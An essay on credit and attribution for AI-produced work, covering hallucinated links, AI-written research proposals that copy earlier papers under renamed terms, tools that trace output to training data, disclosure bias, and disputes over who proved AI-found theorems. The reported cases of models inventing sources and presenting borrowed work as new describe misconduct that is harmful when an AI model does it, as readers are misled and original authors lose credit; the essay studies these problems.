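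AI systems sometimes give links that don't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined links from ten AI systems, most of which are now well out of date. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Two systems designed to write long research reports invented links more than twice as often as the others, taken together.

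This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy. The models could then replace bad links before finishing their answers, and the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 5–16% to under 1%.

Simply asking a model whether a reference is real works much less well. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with access to online search judged 100 references, half of them invalid. They were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing.

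Several tests have looked at news, where readers can usually identify the original publisher. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters, working in 18 countries and 14 languages, judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing. According to the EBU report, the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study.

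CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a narrower test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in March 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 1,600 queries, according to Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News*. Fortune (2025) reports that more than 60% of the answers were wrong and that the tools rarely indicated uncertainty. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to eWeek.

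The Tow Center's test is more relevant to credit than most because it measured whether models could identify who published particular words, not just whether a page supported them. The test is old by AI standards, so current models may have different error rates.

### Borrowed ideas in AI-written research

A missing source is hardest to notice when the model has also changed the wording. Gupta and Pruthi told experts to assume that a source existed and to search for it, and the experts found that 24% of 50 AI-written research documents copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work. That figure depends on those instructions, since earlier reviewers had rated similar proposals for novelty without suspecting plagiarism.

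The experts gave each document a score from 1 to 5. A 5 meant every part of the method matched one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant a significant part combined two or three earlier papers without credit. A 3 meant a fair resemblance but no exact match, and a 1 meant the document was completely original. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors by email whether they agreed.

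Seven documents had a confirmed score of 5 and five had a confirmed score of 4, making up the 24%. The share was 36% when cases where the earlier authors could not be reached were included. In four cases, the earlier authors lowered the expert's score by at least two points. This suggests that people who expect plagiarism can overestimate it, and that the emails were a useful check.

One of the confirmed documents was a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is. Other researchers had published it as a good example of AI-generated research, and expert reviewers had not noticed that it matched an existing paper step by step. The proposal used new names for the paper's concepts, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix".

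The study didn't compare the AI proposals with proposals written by people. Human researchers also overlook earlier work, so we can't tell from these results whether AI models borrow more than people do.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could catch this kind of borrowing. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify the copying under three conditions.

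| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised proposal and the original paper | 89% | 89% |
| The proposal and a search engine for research papers | 51% | 69% |
| The proposal only | 1% | 33% |

Both models recognised most of the copies when they had the original to compare, so the main difficulty was finding the original. Turnitin, which many universities use to check for plagiarism, and OpenScholar, an AI system for searching research papers, detected none of the 36 disguised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

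All of the test proposals were copies, so the percentages don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag an original proposal. A detector that flagged every proposal would have scored 100%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both missed copies and false alarms. They made 380 disguised proposals from 95 recent papers, and ran each check once with the source paper in a pool of up to 20 and once without it.

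One method Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested was a version of the check built into the system that had written most of Gupta and Pruthi's proposals. It rejected all 380 copies when the original was in the pool, but it also rejected 359 of them when the original was missing. They also built a new check that compares each claim in a proposal with earlier claims. It rejected 367 copies when the original was in the pool and only 18 when it wasn't.

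That is a large improvement in recognising a copy, but the original is much easier to find in a pool of 20 papers than it would be in practice. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a much larger pool. AI models wrote new papers by merging two to four existing ones, and six teams tried to find the originals among 100,000 articles. The best system placed 85% of the originals among its first ten results. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than using longer passages.

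Technical terms often survive paraphrasing, which helps a search engine find the original. But the organisers had removed generated papers that kept too few traces of their sources, so a careful plagiarist might be harder to catch. Even with a list of ten candidates, someone still has to decide whether any of them deserved credit.

Newer systems that write proposals in several steps may borrow less. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated one proposal from each of five systems. The two highest-rated systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.17 for a simpler one that criticised and revised its own drafts. This is weak evidence about borrowing, because the study covered only five proposals and nobody searched for sources. Experts had also thought the "resonance graph" proposal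 was new.

### Tracing output to the training data

If a model can't name its source, a developer with access to the training data can search for it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, which makes this possible for outsiders too. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data, about 3.2 billion documents, in under five seconds on average. It works in four main steps:

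1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words, and drops common phrases.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each remaining stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the user's question and the whole answer.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the training text in advance, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

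Models reproduce training text word for word, but how often depends on how long a match must be to count. Any answer will share short phrases with billions of documents. Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2024 study that found substantial word-for-word matches between AI-written poems and text on the web. OLMoTrace also found a calculation from a model's solution to a mathematics competition problem verbatim in the model's training data.

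A match between a model's output and a training document does not show that the document caused the output. In one example, OLMoTrace found ten training documents containing a model's statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. Removing any one of them would probably not have changed the output. A model could also put together a familiar sentence from other material without having been trained on any document that contains it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of an answer or as citations for it.

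A match also doesn't show who deserves the credit. An OLMo model wrote a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool matched them to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo Baggins shouts that line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan writer was probably borrowing it too.

The tool can also miss a real source because it looks only for exact wording. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it often failed to identify the source of longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables. It would have the same trouble with a proof that a model had reworded.

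The ideal way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to retrain the model without that document and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every answer would take far too much computing power. Mathematical methods can estimate the effect without retraining, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that these also need too much computing power to work on trillions of words.

### Training a model to remember its sources

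Another approach, which Khalifa and colleagues call source-aware training, is to change the training so that the model learns where each fact came from. They tested it on a small model with 100,000 short documents about fictional people, each with its own label. One document stated that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, and its label, "bro-goo-aus-joh", was made from the surnames of the people in it.

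The model first trained on all the documents with their labels. It then trained to answer questions and give the right label, using only half of the documents. On questions about the other half, it answered 89% correctly, and its first choice of label was right for 47% of those correct answers.

Repeating the label after every sentence worked best, but it made the training text about 80% longer. Placing the label once at the end worked poorly, apparently because the model connected it with the document as a whole and not with each fact. This placement worked reasonably well only if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the label. Because developers usually join several documents together for training, Khalifa and colleagues also had to stop the model from connecting one document's label with its neighbour's text.

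The experiment shows that a model can learn some sources, but its conditions were favourable. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the right source was never in doubt. The researchers also limited the model to existing labels, so it could not invent one.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to real text from Wikipedia, the wider web and research papers, and trained models on many rewordings of the same facts. But in real text, thousands of pages may state the same fact, and most of their authors learned it from somebody else. Even a model that remembered every page would still have to work out who had the idea first.

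## Who should get the credit when a model supplies the work?

Readers should credit each contributor, including the model, for what they did. Leaving out the model's name does it no obvious harm, because it has no career, but the omission can mislead readers about the person who presents the work. The reputational account applies here too, because a model's work can bring false credit to the user, the model or the company that built it.

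| Case | Who may get false credit | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| A chat answer that nobody signs | The model and its developer | The author of the source, and users who overestimate the model |
| An essay that a student signs | The student | The teacher and the other students |
| A research result | The human authors, the model or its developer | Earlier researchers, rivals and readers |

### Chat answers and essays

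Suppose a user asks a model how many checks a code needs, and the model reproduces Noga Alon's proof without naming him. The user never shows the answer to anyone. Nobody has claimed to be the author, but the user may well think the model devised the proof and admire it for that. The developer benefits, because impressed users are more likely to pay for a subscription. Alon misses out on one person's admiration, which is a small loss, but the model may also omit his name for everyone else who asks.

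False credit also harms the user. Someone who thinks a model invented a proof that it only repeated may trust it with a problem nobody has solved. Silver and Shaw gave a similar reason for people's dislike of false credit. Most chat answers are unlikely to mislead users this way, since someone who asks why the sky is blue won't think the model discovered the explanation.

People can also give a machine credit that belongs to its users. The auction house Christie's sold the AI-generated *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* in 2018 as the work of a machine. But as Youngblood and colleagues point out, people had assembled the training pictures and chosen which result to print.

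A student who signs an essay written by a model gets false credit. No human ghostwriter loses out, although classmates may if the teacher grades on a curve. Most people object anyway, as did the 86% who condemned passing off an AI-written story as one's own. The amount of false credit depends on what the reader assumes. Teachers normally read an essay as evidence of what a student can do. A customer who gets a polite letter from a bank doesn't admire the clerk's prose, so it hardly matters to the customer whether a model drafted it.

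Users don't always feel that work a model supplies is theirs. Youngblood and colleagues describe a caption-writing contest in which teams of people and AI took the top places but felt less ownership of what they wrote. People often still claim authorship of text they don't feel they own, which researchers call the "AI ghostwriter effect."

### The cost of disclosing AI help

These users could tell readers that AI helped them, but readers tend to think less of writing when they learn this. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured this effect in people and AI models. They chose 30 versions from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells the same dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They then had GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, retell the story in the same 30 styles.

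The judges, 556 people and 13 AI models, compared Queneau's version with GPT-4's and chose the one that better matched the intended style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and others saw the names swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

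The passages were the same throughout. People chose GPT-4's version 13.7 percentage points more often when it was labeled as Queneau's than when it was labeled as GPT-4's. When the AI models chose, the gap was 34.3 points.

Those gaps are between true and false labels, so an honest writer would probably lose less. GPT-4's version scored 7.5 points lower among people and 19.6 points lower among AI models with correct labels than with no labels. Queneau's fame may also have swayed the judges. Haverals and Martin found similar gaps with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on AI models.

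Haverals and Martin suggest that models picked up their bias from human culture during training. Some organisations already use models to grade essays and screen job applications. If the bias extends to these tasks, an applicant who admits to using AI could be penalised more by a model than by a human reader.

Saying nothing about a model's role also has an advantage. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people guessed whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures. AI had made 26 of them, and the median participant guessed right 60% of the time. Participants thought a human had made their own favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while everyone else thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The pattern was similar whether a human or AI had made the favourite.

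Participants named their favourite after making their guesses, so some may have chosen from the pictures they already believed were human work. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it.

A writer who doesn't mention using AI can therefore get false credit without lying, most likely from readers who love the work. Getting caught would hurt the writer, but few will be caught, because readers who guess whether AI was used are right only slightly more often than chance. Writers who disclose their use of AI have to compete with those who don't.

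A rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use would remove this disadvantage if everyone obeyed it. SODA, a leading conference on algorithms, had such a rule for its 2027 meeting. *On AI Disclosures* (2026) describes the results, as seen by William Kretschmer, a member of the committee that chose the papers. At least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were poor and relied heavily on AI. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission and were testing whether it would get past the reviewers. Authors who broke the rule were rarely disciplined, and few of those who meant well disclosed enough detail to be useful.

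This is one reviewer's experience, and he could not see who wrote the papers. But it suggests that a vague, weakly enforced rule can make the problem worse, because honest authors accept the penalty while dishonest ones avoid it.

Kretschmer still wants disclosure to be compulsory, but much more detailed. He begins his essay by explaining that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples, search for legal precedents, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and that all of the writing is human. Readers can therefore credit him for the prose. If he had written only "AI-assisted", some would have given him less credit, as if a model had written the whole essay.

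### Who proved the theorem?

Mathematicians have had to face these questions quickly. The MathHelm scientific committee's *Introducing MathHelm* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had generated. It also announces a place for mathematicians to discuss such papers. There is still no agreed way to describe who proved a theorem when a model found the proof.

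Accounts published on the same day credited the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 in different ways. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the line beneath. The article describes 10,000 AI agents working under those mathematicians' direction.

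The American Mathematical Society named no model in its statement, which appears in Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026). The Society traced the achievement from Navier and Stokes to recent work by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It then credited Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with help from new technologies, and credited OpenAI's mathematicians with the last steps.

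Each description is partly right, but they give readers different ideas about who can do what. Someone who saw only the headline might think that anyone with a good model could have done it. But OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", Axios reports. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the models' output on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

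Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the most credit to lose. Buckmaster credited the pair with the ideas behind his and Alpöge's approach, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The first version of OpenAI's paper cited neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, according to the mathematician Emily Riehl (2026), who checked her memory against an internet archive. Later that day OpenAI replaced it with a version one page longer that cited them.

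The missing citations don't prove that OpenAI's model used their ideas, and OpenAI says its proof differs significantly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But Quanta's reporter thought the intellectual debt to the two Spaniards was clear, and a reader of the first version would not have known that they had worked on the problem.

OpenAI offered its rivals, Buckmaster and Alpöge, a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. According to Willison, it also offered to have Buckmaster write a paper about OpenAI's result, but without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Buckmaster declined. Neither man had produced OpenAI's proof, so such a paper could easily have brought Buckmaster false credit, even if it had acknowledged the model.

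OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize for solving the problem, but it still gains admiration by presenting the result as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving.

In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) gives him the main credit and mentions "AI's help". Alpöge gave Claude more credit, writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He added that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. This is useful for other mathematicians to know, because they normally expect the author of a proof to be an expert on everything in it.

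### The paper signed by Claude

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper whose only listed author is "Claude, Anthropic". It addresses the invariant subspace problem, the decades-old question of whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how the paper divides the credit. According to its closing note, an internal research model found the proof on November 14. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing.

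The paper also credits OpenAI. While working on the proof, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had released in October on a related but less ambitious question. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, explains that Claude borrowed the general idea of building the transformation out of blocks but found a different way to make them interact.

This is much better attribution than Alon got from GPT-5, because a reader can see what Claude borrowed and what it added. It was probably also easier to provide, because Claude read the construction while working.

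But one AI paper can credit another accurately and still miss the person who deserves credit. If OpenAI's October paper had left out a human source, as Stephen Miller says an earlier OpenAI paper did, the Claude paper could cite OpenAI correctly and repeat the omission. Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. That check wouldn't reveal the omission, because it doesn't cover who first thought of a step.

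Claude's byline also departs from common publishing rules. In January 2023, the journal *Nature* and arXiv, the site where most mathematicians post their papers before publication, decided that authors should not list an AI tool as an author. They reasoned that authors must take responsibility for a paper, which a tool can't do.

arXiv does let authors use AI as a tool in their research, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, notes. In October 2026 it also tightened its limits on how many papers each person can submit, after monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363.

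Anthropic put its paper on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Antipov also links to a copy on Hexagon, a newer mathematics repository that does not peer-review papers. Hexagon warns that accepting a paper is not a judgment of its correctness or novelty, so readers can't assume anyone there has checked for uncredited sources.

### Can a model deserve credit?

One argument against crediting a model is that it doesn't seem to benefit from credit as people do. Alon can turn credit into grants and invitations, and he can be proud of it. A model has no job to keep, and there is no good evidence that it minds whether anyone admires it. If Anthropic had published the proof without mentioning Claude, Claude would not have lost what Ruby lost when Sarah claimed her song. Another argument is that a model can't answer for its mistakes as an author should, by losing its reputation if the proof turns out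 to be wrong.

Credit also informs the audience. Suppose a mathematician had published Claude's proof as their own. A university might hire them because of it, over a better candidate. Students might choose them as a supervisor, then find that the mathematician couldn't teach what the paper suggested they knew. The false credit would harm all of these people, whether or not Claude has any interest in the matter.

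People's judgments fit this reply. Participants in a study by Brake and colleagues condemned Emma as strongly for entering a poem by ChatGPT in a contest as for entering one by a friend, although only the friend could have wanted recognition.

The two arguments are compatible. The first is a good reason not to treat a model as owed a reward, and the reply is a good reason to tell readers what the model did. A human author can do this in a sentence, such as "Claude found the proof and I checked it", without listing Claude as an author.

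*A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) warns that AI could mass-produce mathematics for paper mills, businesses that sell research papers to scientists. In response, Giovanni Mongardi doubts that people will be able to claim results at all once AI can prove them. In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on the social network Mastodon, he argues that nobody could distinguish someone who buys a finished paper from someone who gives an AI model a known question, then understands the answer and writes it down.

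He is right that the two papers could look identical, and that both would bring false credit to an author who kept quiet. But this is an argument against hiding where the proof came from. An author who discloses it can still claim credit for checking and explaining the proof. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, adds that a person may also have chosen the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument. Someone who buys a finished paper has done none of this. Someone who only types in a famous open question deserves very little credit, though, because everyone in the field already knew it.

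A student has a reason to understate how much a model contributed. Giving the model sole authorship can create the opposite problem by obscuring how much people did. Its developer may benefit from this. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude, so admiration for Claude helps its business and gives it a reason to understate people's contributions. The closing note to Claude's proof mentions the researchers who confirmed it, but many readers will see only the byline.

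A list of who did what makes both kinds of distortion harder. *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026), a set of slides about a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth posed, includes a timeline that marks steps as human or AI, so a reader can admire Knuth for the question without thinking that he wrote the proof. Knuth supplied the question after being stuck on it for weeks, and Claude explored it in 31 rounds over about an hour. Ho Boon Suan then used an OpenAI model to find a construction for nearly all the even-numbered cases, and another OpenAI model wrote a 14-page proof without human editing. Keston Aquino-Michaels later contributed more elegant solutions for both the odd and even cases.

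## What should a model do by default about citing, crediting and imitating?

A model should name the person behind a distinctive idea, mark quotations, and explain common knowledge without naming anyone. It should usually help with style imitations and drafts the user will sign, but never present an invented source as real. These defaults are proposals inferred from the evidence on credit, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted them as a set.

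### What the developers' rules require

The Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganised on October 29, 2026, is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Questions about credit are often among these situations.

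The most relevant rule is in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). It required models to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while still trying to help the user, and neither users nor businesses could switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright, and the model should decline to give them in full and offer to discuss the song's themes. In the other, a user links to a paywalled news article, and the model should explain that it can't bypass the paywall and ask what the user wants to know.

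The rule has probably survived the reorganisation in some form. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged them similar in practice.

Both examples concern permission and payment, so a model that printed the full lyrics would break the rule even if it named the songwriter. A model that explained Noga Alon's proof without naming him might not break it. The rule sets no maximum length for a quotation and doesn't mention style imitation or work that the user will sign. However, OpenAI said in 2025 that its image generator refused requests for the style of an individual living artist.

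Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new version have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The lyrics example has the same weakness. A harder question is how much of the song a model may quote in an essay about it.

OpenAI also made an exception for text that users supplied. A model could translate, summarise or correct such text, and OpenAI told it to assume that the user had the right to provide it. But the model could not fetch the text for a user who gave only a title or web address.

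New guidance in the 2026 version could fill some of the gaps. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), models should consider the people who appear in a piece of work or rely on it, as well as the user, and should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. A model that followed this guidance would include citations in a history article, where historians expect them, but not in a birthday card.

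OpenAI also added a principle for requests that conflict with a user's stated wish to learn a skill. The model should briefly explain the conflict, without lecturing, and let the user choose between having the model do the work and doing it together. A student who had said they wanted to write better could still choose to have the model write the essay.

Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The 84-page document is written mainly for Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically, Fortune (2026) reports. Broad principles can cover unforeseen cases, but users can't predict from them how many lines of a poem Claude will quote. Anthropic (2023) said in a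 US filing that it had taken significant steps to stop people misusing Claude to infringe copyright in existing works.

Models don't always follow these documents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but finding out whether a current model credits its sources still requires testing it.

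### A default for each kind of request

The table gives more detailed defaults. OpenAI's rule on creators supports the default against reproducing whole copyrighted works. The rest are inferences from the experiments, surveys and disputes about credit.

| What the user wants | Proposed default | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of common knowledge | Name no source | The user wants to check it, or experts disagree |
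| A distinctive idea with a known author | Name the author in the sentence | The setting makes names out of place, as in a toast |
| Someone's exact words | Quote a short passage, mark it and name the author | Copyright has expired, or the owner has given permission |
| An answer based on retrieved documents | Link each important claim to its source, and name whoever made the discovery | The user asks for fewer links |
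| The style of a living creator | Write something new and label it as an imitation | The user wants a full-length substitute to sell, or wants to deceive readers |
| The style of a dead creator | Write something new and label it as an imitation | The user wants to pass it off as a lost work |
| Fan fiction | Write it and add a note naming the original creator | The user plans to sell it |
| Material that a community restricts | Explain it without reproducing it | Someone with authority over it has agreed to its release |
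| A draft the user will sign | Write it, and keep any credit owed to other people | The audience is judging the user's own ability |

Most defaults about citing, crediting and imitating should be weak ones, which OpenAI calls guidelines. Context can override a guideline without an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a user who asks for a wedding toast has made it clear that they don't want footnotes.

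Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, a preference the model has inferred from context never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). So if someone who usually deletes references asks for sources, the model should provide them.

The default against inventing sources should be much firmer, because a user can't consent on their readers' behalf to being misled. A novelist can still ask for a fictional book by a fictional professor, since readers won't expect it to exist.

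### Ideas and common knowledge

A model can explain that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without naming anyone. It can decide whether to credit an idea by considering whether specialists connect it with a particular person or group. If textbooks usually explain the idea without naming anyone, a model can do the same.

Yi and colleagues found that most of the biomedical researchers they surveyed considered it plagiarism to use a published idea without credit. The experiments on false credit also support naming the author, although most of the plagiarists in them claimed the work as their own, which a model doesn't do when it explains an idea.

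Naming who devised an idea takes only a few words and gives the user something to search for. Some users will still find the names distracting, such as someone who wants to understand a proof and doesn't care who devised it, but the distraction is small if the model reserves names for distinctive ideas.

A greater difficulty is that a model can mistake a distinctive idea for common knowledge. Nothing in GPT-5's proof about codes, for example, showed that Alon had already published it. If a user plans to publish a result or asks whether it is new, the model should search before answering and report where it looked. "I found nothing in these two databases" is more useful to mathematicians than "this appears to be new", because they then know where they still need to look.

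### Quotations and retrieved documents

A model should put an author's exact words in quotation marks and name the author, even if copyright has expired, because people also object when someone claims a long-dead author's work as their own. If the work is still in copyright, naming the author isn't enough to justify reproducing all of it.

None of the evidence supports a particular word limit. Fifteen words are 1% of a 1,500-word article but could be an entire short poem. A model should therefore consider how much of the work it is quoting and whether the quotation could replace the original, as American courts do. Quoting a couple of lines in an essay about a song would usually be acceptable, but reproducing the full lyrics would not, even if the user asked for them one verse at a time.

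This default will sometimes frustrate people with good reasons for wanting the full text, such as a subscriber who has lost a password. The model usually can't check their reasons, but it can tell them where to buy or borrow the work and help with any text they paste in.

If the model has retrieved documents, it should link each important claim to the page that supports it. It should also credit the people behind a discovery when the page only reports their work. For example, if the model has read only a website's summary of a newspaper's investigation, it should link to the summary and name the newspaper in the sentence.

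Finding an idea's originator takes extra searching, and the model may stop too early and name the wrong one. But if it credited only the pages it happened to retrieve, much of the credit would go to whoever ranks best in search results.

### Styles and fan fiction

The default for imitating style is the least certain, because few studies have measured what people think of honest imitation. A model should usually agree to write a poem about trains in the style of a living poet. US copyright generally allows such imitation, and artists rely on it to learn.

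When a model writes a poem in a poet's style, the poem should not reuse the poet's own lines, and its title should not suggest that the poet wrote it. A label such as "in the manner of", followed by the poet's name, credits the poet for the style and makes people less likely to blame the poet for the result. The label can get lost, since people can crop it out of a picture or copy a poem without its title.

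Selling a complete novel in a living writer's style could reduce that writer's sales, even if every copy had an accurate label. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers often like such imitations. If a user asks for one to sell, the model could instead offer to use particular features the user likes, such as short chapters or an unreliable narrator, without imitating the writer's whole manner.

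A model could do this for everyone who asks, so it may be fair to hold it to a higher standard than a human ghostwriter, who could legally accept the same job. OpenAI's 2025 rule for images was stricter and easier to apply. But a similar rule for text would also prevent a student from getting a practice paragraph to analyse, even though that paragraph would do the writer little or no harm.

A model can't damage a dead creator's career, but the creator's heirs may still earn money from the work. Even long after an author's death, readers can be misled about who wrote something, so the label is still useful.

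Fan fiction needs only a short note naming the original creator. Hardly anyone objected to James's free, credited story, but selling fan fiction is more likely to cause trouble. If the user mentions plans to sell their story, the model should explain that they may need permission.

### Material that communities restrict

A credit line would not have satisfied the Achuar villagers who objected to the recording of Maria's songs. If a source indicates that a community restricts a song, image or story, the model should explain what it is and why it's restricted, but not reproduce it. For example, the model can describe how a Navajo healing ritual uses a dry painting without generating a picture of one.

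OpenAI already applies a similar idea to personal information. KIberblick describes an example from the new Spec in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A song that a mother teaches her daughter can likewise be suitable for one audience and not for another.

This default could do harm if it were too broad. Communities disagree about who may share what, as González and Adrian did, and powerful organisations could use secrecy to silence their critics. The default should therefore cover only reproduction, and leave people free to discuss restricted material or quote briefly from it in criticism. No default can help when the model doesn't know that a restriction exists, which will often be the case.

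It also makes little sense to withhold something that people see every day. A model can draw New Mexico's flag, but if it explains the design, it should mention that the sun is a symbol of Zia Pueblo, which objected to the state's use of it. This compromise is imperfect because the Pueblo never gave permission.

### Drafts that the user will sign

Most drafts that a model writes for people to sign, such as a complaint to a landlord about a boiler, mislead nobody about anything important. The model should write them without a note about AI and let the user decide whether to mention its help.

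A draft that a model writes for a user should still credit other people. If a user asks for a paper based on Alon's argument, the draft should cite Alon, even though the user's name will be at the top. The user may delete the citation, but will at least have had the chance to see it.

Essays for a course, poems for a contest and writing samples for a job are different because their readers are judging the person who signs them. If the context suggests such readers, the model should mention once that they may expect the user's own work. It could offer feedback or a sentence disclosing its help, then let the user choose.

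If a user says that a course forbids AI and asks for an essay that the teacher won't recognize as AI-written, the model should decline and offer help that the course allows, because the essay would clearly deceive the teacher.

Users can easily get round this by not mentioning the rule, so the model will mostly turn away people who are honest about what they want. But interrogating everyone would be worse. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told models never to ask about a user's intentions just to decide whether to refuse. Teachers can prevent cheating more effectively because they know their students and can set work in class. The model is responsible only for not knowingly helping with the deception.

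When users want to disclose AI help, the model should suggest specific wording, such as "I wrote this essay and used Claude to check the grammar", so that they keep credit for their own writing.

### One answer with three amounts of credit

Suppose a user asks why a nearly new car is so much cheaper than a new one. A model could answer without crediting anyone:

> A nearly new car is often much cheaper than a new one, partly because buyers wonder why the owner is selling it. The owner knows whether the car has problems, but the buyer can't easily tell. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars think this is too low and keep their cars, so more of the cars for sale are bad ones, and buyers offer even less.

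It could also add one sentence to credit the distinctive idea:

> The economist George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, in a paper called "The Market for 'Lemons'".

Or it could provide a citation for every sentence. Apart from Akerlof's paper, the sources in this version are imaginary:

> According to a car-pricing website, a nearly new car is often much cheaper than a new one, partly because buyers wonder why the owner is selling it. A consumer magazine points out that the owner knows whether the car has problems, but the buyer can't easily tell. Akerlof wrote in 1970 that buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. An economics textbook explains that owners of good cars keep them, so more of the cars for sale are bad, and buyers offer even less.

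The answer without credit is the quickest to read and as accurate about cars as the others. But a user who wants to know more has no name or title to look up, and may admire the model for an explanation that Akerlof worked out.

Adding the sentence about Akerlof solves most of this and states precisely what he did. Insurers had long known about a similar problem, which is that people who expect to make a claim are keener to buy insurance. It is therefore safe to write that Akerlof described this spiral, but risky to write that he was the first to think of hidden information.

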